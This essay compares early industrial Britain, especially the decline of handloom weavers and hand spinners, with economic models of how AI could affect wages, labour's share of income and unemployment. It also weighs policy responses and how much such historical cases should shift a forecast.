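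No one seriously disputes that weavers became very poor. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. These figures average the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat the income would buy. Weavers who wanted help from Parliament had a reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline. By some accounts, weavers worked four days a week in the best years and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s, which would mean that their hourly pay fell even further than their weekly pay.

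### Why so many stayed

There were almost as many handloom weavers in 1832 as in 1820, although by then their pay was far below what factories offered. The number stayed high partly because weavers had few alternatives. In 1820, factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving. Cotton factories of all kinds had added only 36,000 workers since 1806, compared with 240,000 weavers. They also preferred to hire women and children, who cost less and were easier to discipline. Lancashire had no other booming industry, and returning to farming was difficult because landowners had enclosed many of the commons where poor families used to keep animals.

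Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work. *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson's classic account of these years, describes how a weaver at home decided when to start and stop. His children wound the yarn, his wife took turns at the loom, and the family could talk or sing as they worked and eat together when they chose. In the mill, an overseer made these decisions, workers kept time by a bell, and a man who had sold his own cloth became a "hand". Cottage weavers still depended on merchants for yarn, and their children worked too, but they had far more control over their day than mill workers did.

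Most handloom weavers had no offer of a factory job, so we can infer little about how much they valued that control from the fact that they stayed at home. A weaver who turned down such an offer would be better evidence. In 1820 factory workers in cotton earned 124 pence a week, about 25% more than handloom weavers, so staying at home was worth at least a quarter of his pay to a weaver who refused a job at that wage. That value would include avoiding the factory's dirt and danger as well as keeping his independence.

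The number of handloom weavers fell by 74% between 1832 and 1845. If weavers worked for forty years and no one new had joined, old age and death would have removed roughly a third of them in that time, so tens of thousands must have left the trade in mid-career. Some may have found work in the mills, which installed 125,000 more power looms over the same years. At two looms per weaver, the mills would have needed about 62,500 more weavers, plus assistants, while 167,000 handloom jobs disappeared.

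### Ricardo, Thompson and the conditions for higher wages

In an 1819 speech to Parliament, the economist David Ricardo denied that machines reduced the need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying that he had changed his mind and that machines could harm workers. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that the weavers persuaded him. He had already heard and rejected the theoretical argument in 1817, and he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while the weavers were protesting. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that no document records the moment he was persuaded. Another reading is that he still expected workers to gain in the long run.

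The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson combine Ricardo's worry with Thompson's. They start from the difference between average productivity, which is output per worker, and marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add. Wages depend on marginal productivity. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add 9. The owner buys machines with which the same ten make 300 yards, but an eleventh person could only sweep up and carry yarn, adding the equivalent of 4. Output per worker has tripled, but if the price of cloth stays the same, the most the owner would pay for another worker has fallen by more than half.

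Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if something else increases the demand for workers. Employers may hire more people for work that complements the machines, as when cheap yarn created jobs for weavers. A stronger source of demand is new tasks that people do better than machines. Railways and heavy industry later employed drivers, repairmen, designers and clerks, but Acemoglu and Johnson think such jobs were not widespread until after about 1850. The power loom created little work of either kind, since machines already did most of the spinning.

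Workers also need the power to claim a share. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Mill owners informally agreed not to hire anyone who had walked out on another local employer. Factories weakened workers further, because owners could watch them all day and replace skilled men with children.

The history supports the first part of this argument better than the second. New tasks, votes and trade unions all became more common in the later nineteenth century, so it is hard to tell from Britain alone which of them raised wages. Bargaining could not have done much for the handloom weavers. A bill to give them a minimum wage failed in 1835, but if Allen is right that high pay made the power loom profitable, passing it would have sped up their replacement. Bargaining could have helped factory workers more. Their real pay fell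 by about 10% between 1806 and 1820 and hardly grew until about 1850, even though cotton was the most inventive industry in the country. Some of the gains they missed went to owners, and some to buyers as cheaper cloth.

### New tasks and AI

Acemoglu and Johnson apply the same test to AI. They expect output to rise without much benefit to workers, and jobs to become worse, if firms use AI mainly to replace people and monitor those who remain. They expect the gains to be shared more widely if firms use it to give workers better information and new things to do. They think governments and companies can influence which of these happens. David Autor, another economist at MIT, gives an example of the second use in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* Health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound, a scan that doctors usually perform, obtained high-quality images with an AI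 tool's help.

The economist Anton Korinek doubts in the same article that this would last once AI can do any cognitive task. New tasks help workers only while machines can't do them. Some displaced spinners could turn to handloom weaving because nobody had yet built a good mechanical loom, and this refuge lasted about thirty years. If one technology could learn the new tasks as quickly as the old ones, workers might have no such interval.

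Crafts draws a more hopeful lesson from Britain. He accepts that machines ruined some workers besides the weavers. Threshing machines, for example, took away many farm labourers' winter earnings, which must have hit villages that had already lost their spinning. But new occupations were growing at the same time, as the expansion of the lower middle class shows, and labour's share of national income held up. This is a good reply to the claim that new kinds of work hardly appeared before 1850, but it doesn't show that the people who lost their jobs got the new ones. A spinner in a Suffolk village was poorly placed to become a clerk in Manchester.

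### Longer than a working life

The spinners' losses began in the 1780s and continued until at least the mid-1830s. A woman who lost her spinning work at 20 in 1785 would have been 70 in 1835, when national wages were only starting to rise quickly. Any benefit to her would have come through her husband's or children's earnings. Schneider adds that the share of British women in paid work did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, and thinks the end of spinning was probably an important reason. Changes in law, custom and men's pay must also have mattered over so long a period.

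How a weaver fared depended on when he started. A weaver who started at 20 in 1780 had about 25 years of rising pay and was 50 before the worst of the decline, so he may have done better over his life than he would have without the machines. One who started at 20 in 1805 did so when pay was at its peak. By the age of 45, his nominal wage was 27% of what it had been when he started. If he was still weaving at 65, he was one of the 43,000 handloom weavers who remained.

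Wages recovered after 1830, but not for weavers who stayed at the handloom. Allen finds that in Lancashire, weavers and building labourers earned similar amounts around 1770, but by the mid-nineteenth century the labourers earned three to four times as much as the weavers. A weaver's daughter who went into the mill in the 1820s would have waited until about 1850 for a substantial rise in factory pay. A weaver's son could earn much more than his father if he had learned a different trade.

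## Which of the historical causes could operate with AI

Fast growth from AI would remove the main reason for low pay in early industrial Britain, which was that output per worker grew so slowly that there was little to share. Other causes could return. Machines might take over work faster than investors can equip the remaining workers, software that does people's jobs might multiply as the population once did, and housing or energy might become expensive as bread did. Economists have built models of most of these risks. They disagree about whether wages would rise or fall, largely because they assume different things will be scarce.

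### Capital per worker and the labour share

Allen's account of the British pause relied on a low elasticity of substitution, and the same number matters for AI. Suppose labour receives 60% of income and capital 40%, and capital per effective worker then rises by 10%. With σ as the elasticity, the new division of income is:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = (40 ÷ 60) × 1.1^(1 − 1/σ)

| Elasticity | Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
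|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | +3.4% | +18% |
| 1 | 60% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| 2 | 59% | +3.9% | +2.0% |

When capital is a poor substitute for labour, the owners of new machines need people to run them and bid up wages. When it is a good substitute, they need fewer people, so wages rise by less than output and labour's share falls. The wage still rises in every row of the table because, with capital and labour as the only inputs and competitive markets, more capital always increases what an extra worker adds to output.

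In Allen's model of Britain, technology made each worker more effective, which reduced capital per effective worker and lowered labour's share of income. AI that helps people work faster could have the same effect until investment catches up. AI that does the work by itself moves tasks from labour to capital, which changes the model's production function. A low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour then protects workers much less.

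*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a separate input that substitutes for labour and complements ordinary capital. More AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1. It lowers the wage only if that elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is one-third, more AI would raise the wage but lower labour's share at any elasticity between 1 and 3.

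### A smaller share of a larger total

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) goes further and argues that a lower labour share would raise average pay in all twelve rich countries studied. Autor and Kausik reason that if workers did everything by hand, a country's machines would be useless, and if machines did everything, workers would earn nothing. Pay may therefore peak at some labour share in between, and they prove that the location of any such peak depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that a 1% fall in the US labour share raises wages by 2.4%, and that the falling share produced about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

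The proof is sound, but the estimates depend on the unit in which they measure capital. When the elasticity is 1, their model reduces to:

wage = labour share × productivity × (capital per hour of work)^(1 − labour share)

If each hour of work uses $200 of capital and the labour share falls from 60% to 59%, the exponent on 200 rises by 0.01 and the wage rises by 3.7%. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the 200 becomes 0.2 and the wage falls by 3.2%. A real effect can't depend on the choice of unit. The results differ because both calculations hold productivity constant while the labour share changes. This amounts to assuming that every technology would produce the same output with one unit of capital per hour of work, whether that unit is a dollar or a thousand dollars.

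So pay can rise while labour's share of income falls, but these estimates don't show that it usually would. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They expect wages to fall too if labour's share falls because a few firms gain the power to charge more or pay less.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates what different rates of AI progress would mean for workers by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. In the model, labour or capital can perform each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the economy needs all of them in fairly fixed proportions. The model assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

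| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030. It does nine-tenths of that work without a person, and people get no new tasks. Labour's share falls steeply even though the elasticity is well below 1, because when AI takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to capital, however little money the switch saves.

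The 9.7% rise in the average wage applies only to people who still have jobs. Once unemployment is included, total labour income is 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, so nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

### When capital is slow to arrive

Allen's explanation for the British pause reappears in these scenarios as the supply of capital. If AI creates a sudden demand for data centres and equipment, the cost of renting capital rises, and its owners take gains that would otherwise have gone into wages. For small changes, the effect on wages is:

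change in wage ≈ productivity gain − ⅔ × rise in the cost of capital

The productivity gain is the fraction of tasks AI can affect, times how often people use it for them, times the saving on each use. In the substantial scenario this is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 5.4%. The cost of capital rises by about 4.5%, which subtracts 3 percentage points and leaves a wage gain of 2.4% under the formula. The exact solution, before allowing for unemployment, is 1.9%.

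The next table shows the extreme scenario under different assumptions about how much the supply of capital grows when the cost of renting it rises by 1%.

| Extra capital for a 1% higher rental cost | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (their main assumption) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

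The same technology can therefore cut the average wage by a tenth or raise it by almost a third. Korinek and colleagues chose 3% because investors worldwide finance computing equipment, which takes a year or two to build. Five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital. British industry around 1800 depended mainly on the savings of British landlords and capitalists, so capital should be easier to raise now. But far more would be needed, since even under their main assumption the capital stock must be 56% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI.

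Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes a scenario even closer to Engels' pause. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task a person can.) The paper ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines take over those that need the least first. In this scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. With so many people competing for the remaining tasks, labour stops being scarce, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. Owners of capital keep investing until labour is scarce again, after which wages rise in line with output.

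The recovery depends on there being some tasks that machines still cannot do. If human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse in this model no matter how much people save.

Wage recovery also depends on who saves. In a model by Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), only capitalists and skilled workers save, much as Allen assumed that British workers saved nothing. Wages fall at first and eventually rise, but this can take generations. The result can be worse when saving comes from wages. Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the young save out of their wages. When automation cuts those wages, saving falls and the capital stock shrinks.

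### Pay when machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from the case in which wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. It assumes that computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost, that computing power grows without limit and that markets are competitive. No firm would then pay a person more than it costs to rent computers for the same work. If computers could replace a bookkeeper for $30,000 a year, that would be the most a bookkeeper could earn. Computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not, so labour's share of income tends towards zero.

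Even so, Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. He imagines moving a small, representative group of them to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to and earn their old wages. If they earned less than that in the economy with AI, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so no such move can raise it, and their pay in the economy with AI must be at least their old wages. This applies to the sum of all wages, so people with some skills could still lose heavily.

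The argument fails if the zone needs anything scarce besides labour, as Restrepo acknowledges. A farming village without AI would still need land and fuel, and might have to outbid a data centre for them. Machines and buildings are also scarce in the short run, which is why the average wage can fall by 9% in one version of the extreme scenario. Restrepo expects the losses to be limited because AI could also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review a wider set of models and conclude that wages could rise or fall after full automation, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

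### Winners and losers among workers

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how AI changes pay among workers and leaves out capital. In the model, people build AI. Some workers, such as machine-learning engineers, can either build it or work elsewhere. Others, such as routine coders and customer service staff, do work that AI can replace, but can also help to build it. Teachers, doctors and managers neither build AI nor do work it can replace, but they become more productive as it gets cheaper. The model assumes competitive markets, a fixed number of people in each group, and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between inputs.

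A replaceable worker can't earn more than the price of the AI that does the same job, so her pay falls as AI improves. In one illustration, Jackson and Kanik make the three groups equal in size and in importance to production. Their formulas imply the following changes from when firms first use AI to when all replaceable workers have left ordinary production.

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Total output | +10% |
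| Pay of workers who build AI | +65% |
| Pay of teachers, doctors and managers | +10% |
| Pay of replaceable workers | −45% |

Once the replaceable workers all have jobs building AI, their pay rises with output again. If they have no role in building it, their pay keeps falling as AI improves. Britain's hand spinners were closer to the second case, because the machine-makers and mills had few jobs for women in Suffolk.

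Retraining helps the people who move into better-paid work, but during the transition it does not narrow the pay gap between workers who build AI and workers whom AI can replace. Additional builders make AI cheaper, which lowers the pay of everyone who competes with it.

Taxes could leave every group better off. In the illustration, a 27% tax on the builders' pay would restore the replaceable workers to their old income and still leave the builders 20% above theirs. This assumes that nobody works less or moves abroad because of the tax. The model also has no owners of capital, so workers in a competitive market always receive all of the income. It therefore leaves out the shift from wages to profits that dominates the extreme scenario for 2030.

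### Workers that can be copied

Human population growth is very unlikely to hold wages down again. Between 1770 and 1820, Britain's population grew several times faster than its output per worker. In the extreme scenario, output is growing by about 15% a year in 2030, which doubles it every five years, and no human population can grow nearly that fast. People also don't reliably have more children as they become richer, since schooling and paid work often lead them to have fewer. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure for centuries" as an account of biological humans. That is too harsh on its record before 1800, but fair for rich countries since then.

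Digital workers could make the Malthusian model apply again. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that land was the scarce input for most of history, until the Industrial Revolution made labour scarce instead. If AI makes labour reproducible, people could lose the advantage they get from that scarcity.

The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in detail in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which considers what would happen if engineers could copy a human brain into a computer. Suppose such a copy can earn $50,000 a year and its hardware and electricity cost $10,000 a year. Anyone who makes another copy gains $40,000 a year, so people make more. Each additional copy competes for the same jobs and lowers the wage, until the wage is close to $10,000 and copying is no longer profitable. If hardware then becomes cheaper, the wage falls again. This adjustment took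 generations in Malthus's world because new workers had to be born and grow up, but it could happen faster with digital workers, since adding one requires only a computer.

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, applied the argument to any machine that can substitute for human labour, not only copied brains. He found that economic growth could become ten or more times faster while wages fell as fast as computer prices. He expected wages to rise first. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers initially do only the jobs that suit them best, which makes people more valuable in the remaining jobs. Wages fall once computers can do most jobs.

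Hanson and Restrepo reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how useful each additional computer is. In Restrepo's model, additional computing power stays equally useful, so the rent on a computer stops falling, and so does the wage that depends on it. If limited land or energy makes each additional computer less useful than the last, the rent and the wage can both keep falling.

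Wages would also fall more slowly if the law restricted copying or if one company controlled the best AI. Jackson and Kanik find that a monopolist would charge more for AI and sell less of it, which would protect replaceable workers for a time but reduce total output.

When wages fell too low in a Malthusian economy, people died or had fewer children, and labour became scarce again, which raised wages. Digital workers don't eat, so their numbers can keep growing and hold human wages below the cost of food and rent. Matthew Barnett discusses this danger in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*.

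People could still live well if they owned computers, land or companies. Hanson expected total wealth to rise enough that everyone could gain, if necessary through a tax on the digital workers, but that wealth might not reach everyone. Someone with no savings, land or government support would have only their labour to sell, and it would be worth $10,000 a year.

The result also depends on whose welfare counts. In another piece for Econlib, Caplan and Hanson agree that humans might keep a high standard of living while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep running. Hanson regards those machines as descendants of humanity, while Caplan regards them as machines. Suppose 10 billion people go from 20 units of consumption each to 100, and a trillion digital workers are added with 1 unit each. If only humans count, average consumption has risen fivefold. If the digital workers have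 experiences that matter, the average has fallen by about 90%, to about 2. If welfare is added up instead of averaged, the result depends on whether a digital life on 1 unit is worth living. Hanson expected most digital workers to value their lives, even when those lives were hard or short, because the ones that did would be the ones that multiplied.

### Ninety years of growth in three

British output per worker grew by less than 1% a year even after 1830. An economy growing at the rate that the extreme scenario reaches by 2030 would take a little over three years to match the rise in British output per worker between 1770 and 1860.

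Some forecasters expect capabilities to advance at least that quickly. *AI 2027* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes very rapid progress over two or three years. Korinek and colleagues list it among the accounts most comparable to their extreme scenario. In a survey of 10,980 American adults that they ran in August 2026, 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40% thought it never would.

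The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. A Carnegie Endowment survey of the debate places them among "the patient", who expect AI to displace workers over several decades, and Korinek among "the alarmed", who expect it to replace much white-collar labour in about a decade.

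These views conflict less than they seem to, because AI may be able to do a task well before firms use it for that task. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about 10% of the work it could help with. If that figure were still 10% in 2030, instead of the 40% in their substantial scenario, the productivity gain would be a quarter as large. Steam power is a precedent for long delays, but early engines were expensive to run and improved slowly. Software can be delivered to a new office in minutes, so a long delay would have to come from the firms themselves.

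A faster transition would probably shorten the lag but make the losses in each year of it larger. If someone earns 10% less than they otherwise would have, and this lasts forty years, they lose four years' pay in total. A 40% loss lasting five years adds up to only two years' pay. But a family can usually adjust to a 10% cut, while a 40% cut may force them out of their home.

Slow change also lets an occupation shrink through retirement, without anyone losing a job. If careers last forty years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5% in three and a half years. Even if no young people entered these occupations, retirement would account for only about 9 points of that, and more than half of the reduction would have to come from people leaving in mid-career. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang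 and Wong, 2026), AI eventually triples productivity but cuts employment by 23%, and half of the job losses occur within five years.

The shock to workers depends partly on whether computing power or know-how limits automation. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total pay rises throughout, although people in particular jobs have temporary losses. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for a method that works, they adopt it as soon as it appears, and pay for the affected skill can drop suddenly. A later version of Korinek and Suh's paper likewise concludes that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. However, slowing automation means the economy gives up a growing fraction of its potential output.

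### Votes, strikes and taxes

Workers in today's democracies have far more political power than the handloom weavers, few of whom could vote and none of whom had a legal right to bargain collectively. Nearly all adults can now vote, unions are legal, and governments run large systems of pensions, health care and unemployment benefit.

In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. The United States spends roughly that share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare combined, but no government has ever made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

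Compensating workers is harder when AI replaces many of them but saves little money. Korinek and colleagues modeled a case with the capabilities of the substantial scenario, scarce capital and no new tasks for workers. GDP was 7.2% higher, but protecting the income of cognitive workers would have taken 84% of the gain.

Labour market rules can more easily change whether workers lose pay or jobs than prevent the loss. If wages in the extreme scenario adjust freely, pay in cognitive occupations is 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of these workers are unemployed. If wages barely adjust, their pay is 3% higher than without AI, but their unemployment rate reaches 24%. A union that protected its members' wages could therefore leave more of them without work, much as the weavers' high pay gave mill owners a reason to install power looms.

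Strikes also work only if employers need the strikers. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that nobody would miss our work after full automation. Some people fear that governments would also need their citizens less. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that labour taxes are the largest source of government revenue, which gives governments a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. That reason would weaken if most revenue came from AI companies instead. They compare this to oil states, whose rulers can neglect the population without losing much revenue.

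The comparison has some force, but they overstate it. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is far from true of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oil wealth there is more clearly associated with weak political rights than with poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that it matters a great deal who holds power when the money arrives. Autor and Kausik cite Norway's national investment fund as an example of how to share such income. But AI might replace the clerks, soldiers and police officers a government relies on, which oil never did, so the danger could be greater than the experience of the oil states suggests.

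Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process and companies already count for billing. Countries would collect it where people use AI, so those without AI companies would also receive revenue. The tax could replace some of the lost taxes on wages, but it would not restore governments' reason to care whether people can work.

### Housing and energy instead of bread

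Cheap cotton did little for British working families when bread was expensive. AI could cause prices to diverge in a similar way. Korinek suggests in the NBER article *The Economics of Transformative AI* that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. The supply of land in central London, for example, is fixed however many computers factories make.

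Suppose pay rises by 10%, the prices of housing and energy rise by 30%, and everything else becomes 10% cheaper. A renting family that spends 40% of its budget on housing and energy would see its cost of living rise by 6% and its real pay by less than 4%. A family that owns its home outright and spends 10% of its budget on energy would see its real pay rise by 17%. If housing and energy prices rose by 60% instead, the renters would be about 7% worse off than before.

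Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of minerals or other materials can eventually stop growth and worsen the fall in wages. Britain escaped a similar limit, the supply of land, by turning to coal. New power stations could do the same for AI if companies can build them quickly enough. The supply of housing depends more on local rules about what people may build. Governments can change those rules, as Parliament eventually repealed the Corn Laws, but many voters own homes and gain when prices rise.

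## How much the two cases should move a forecast

Economic models disagree about whether AI would raise or lower wages, so some forecasters turn to history. How much early farming and industrial Britain should change their forecasts depends on what happened in each case, how closely AI resembles it, and why people chose these two cases rather than others.

### Welfare over thousands of years

In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tries to chart the average quality of human life since prehistory. He guesses that life became noticeably worse when farming began, improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution, and is now better than ever. He thinks very little is known about the period between those two changes.

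Karnofsky is not confident about the effect of farming. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, he argues that farming societies had permanent rulers, often kept slaves, and may have had twice the rate of violent death of nomadic foragers. He found no clear gain in child survival, height or length of life to offset this. He marks the trend between 10,000 BCE and 1800 as unknown for eight of the 16 aspects of life he considered.

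The fall in Karnofsky's chart reflects these judgements and is not separate evidence for them. The chart mostly follows the logarithm of world income per head. Karnofsky assumed that 75% of people before farming lived in nomadic, fairly equal groups, and he treated that way of life as equivalent to a fourfold rise in income. He calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. It is also a large adjustment, since the estimates Muehlhauser charts show world output per head rising only about three and a half times over the whole nineteenth century.

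Muehlhauser plotted six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per head, extreme poverty, energy use, military power and the share of people living in democracies. All six barely changed until about 1800 and then improved steeply, if one accepts military power as a stand-in for technology in general. Life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, compared with the 36 years gained since. He says little about farming because the data are limited.

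These charts support the view that a technology as important as industrial machinery can eventually bring enormous gains, but they can't show whether the first two generations benefited. Britain had only about 1% of the world's people in 1800, so forty years of flat British wages would be invisible in a global average covering three millennia.

Karnofsky also warns against treating two centuries of improvement as a general law that progress makes life better. He would be more inclined to believe in one if the lowest estimates of prehistoric life expectancy, about 20 years, were right, because health would then have improved slowly throughout history. He limits his conclusion about the industrial era to humans, since factory farming has been terrible for animals.

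### The argument over Engels' pause

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes the fullest recent case against using Engels' pause to predict the effects of AI. It cites the economist Robert Gordon's finding that output per head in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year since 1300. New technology spread slowly, so jobs disappeared slowly too. British wages grew at least as fast during the pause as in the previous half-century, and the number of people in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. The Economist blames workers' hardship on war and grain tariffs rather than machines.

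The point about slow productivity growth is sound, and Crafts reached much the same conclusion. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Britain's population grew about as fast as employment, so the rise in employment mostly reflects population growth. The Economist also says that the mix of British jobs changed little before the 1850s, but hand spinning had employed about 8% of the population and was gone by the 1830s. A series that shows little change in those years probably misses many women who worked at home. In the most detailed model of the Corn Laws, the tariffs lowered real wages by only about 1%.

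ITIF's essay against the analogy cites research that found larger material gains after 1820 than optimists had claimed, and a labour share that changed little between 1820 and 1870. Both findings cover years too late to test the claim that workers gained little between 1790 and 1820. ITIF also argues that competition forced firms with new machines to cut their prices, which left owners no lasting pool of profit. This did happen with cotton, but many of the buyers who benefited lived abroad. The essay's advice to distrust anything Engels wrote does not affect the modern estimates of the pause, which come from wage and price records.

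By contrast, the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) treats the early industrial period as a warning. It says that wages caught up after new kinds of work became more common in the later nineteenth century, whereas much recent AI is designed to automate existing work. It adds that real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century despite rising productivity.

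Sarah O'Connor, in her Financial Times column, thinks both sides are looking at the wrong evidence. The wage data are patchy, and British workers in 1800 had no universal suffrage, legal unions or welfare state, so she sees little reason to expect wages to behave the same way now. People also fought over health, child labour, security and independence, which wage series don't measure. She repeats a suggestion by Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab to read novels of the period, such as Elizabeth Gaskell's *North and South*.

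Novels can alert a forecaster to harms they would otherwise overlook, but they can't show how common those harms were, and few novelists were mill workers. O'Connor's best example, the loss of hand spinning, comes from research that counted parishes and workers. Her argument is therefore a better reason to measure more things than to stop measuring.

### Cases that people remember

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar enough to inform a prediction. The adoption of farming and British industrialisation are a poor reference class by themselves, partly because writers often choose them for the gap they show between growth and welfare.

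Suppose there have been 20 episodes of rapid growth, and typical living standards lagged far behind output in five of them. Historians write more about those five, because there is more to explain. A forecaster who picks two cases from their books will find a lag in both. She would have found the same thing if living standards had lagged in 15 of the 20, so she can't tell from her two cases whether the number is five or 15.

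The actual selection of these two cases is less extreme. Farming and industrialisation would be famous even if everyone had gained immediately, because they changed the economy more than anything else in history. They are therefore some evidence about very large changes, but weaker evidence than two cases drawn at random would be. Looking for episodes in which growth was widely shared helps correct this bias.

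| Episode | Output | Typical living standards |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's first farmers | Total output rose greatly; output per head uncertain | Height probably fell by 1–2 cm and infections probably rose |
| Britain, 1790–1830 | +20% per worker | Real consumption wage +5% |
| Britain, 1830–1860 | +32% per worker | Real consumption wage +35% |
| United States, 1947–1973 | About +90% per head | Median family income roughly doubled |
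| South Korea, 1960–1990 | At least sevenfold per head | Life expectancy rose from about 55 to 72 |

The American case is a useful contrast because the United States was then the world's leading economy and could not grow by copying a richer one. According to The Economist, output per head grew by 2.5% a year, the fastest ever for a leading economy. At times, jobs shifted between industries and occupations more than twice as fast as they do today. According to Steckel, industrialisation also greatly improved the economic position of the South, a poorer region, after the Second World War. The economic historian Robert Fogel finds that inequality in income, body size and length of life fell over the twentieth century as a whole.

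South Korea grew much faster, at nearly 7% a year, and its people became healthier as well as richer. The NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, an international network of health researchers, estimates that South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 cm taller than those born in 1896, the largest increase in any country. Some of this gain came before the boom. Growth also burdened workers in ways that income and height don't measure, because factory weeks often exceeded 50 hours and governments suppressed independent unions until the late 1980s.

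Neither country closely resembles an economy transformed by AI. South Korea adopted technology that already existed elsewhere, and factories in both countries needed large numbers of workers. American unions were unusually strong after the war. But both countries show that rapid growth doesn't always leave ordinary people behind for decades, and the flat wages that the IMF describes since the late twentieth century show that modern institutions don't always prevent this.

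### An illustrative update

A small calculation shows how much the two cases could change a forecast. Suppose the question is whether typical living standards would lag far behind output for a decade if AI made output grow very fast. "Far behind" could mean that the median household's real consumption grows less than half as fast as output per head.

A forecaster can represent her uncertainty with a beta distribution, which spreads belief over every possible rate between 0 and 100%. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is:

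chance of a lag = a ÷ (a + b)

Each past case with a lag adds 1 to a, and each case without one adds 1 to b. Less relevant cases add less than 1. The table starts with a = 2 and b = 2. Its results are not estimates of what AI will do.

| Treatment of the cases | Calculation | Chance of a lag |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |
| Both show a lag and are fully relevant | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Both show a lag, with a quarter weight each | 2.5 ÷ 4.5 | 56% |
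| Farming shows a lag and Britain does not, with a quarter weight each | 2.25 ÷ 4.5 | 50% |
| Both show a lag, but the United States and South Korea do not, with a quarter weight each | 2.5 ÷ 5 | 50% |

The starting values, a Beta(2,2) distribution, represent having no strong view. The distribution has a mean of 50% and puts 90% probability on rates between about 14% and 86%. This is a reasonable place to begin given how much the economic models disagree, but other starting values are defensible. A forecaster who thinks competition and elections usually spread the gains might start with a = 1 and b = 4, which gives 20%. The two cases would then raise her forecast to 43% at full weight or 27% at a quarter weight.

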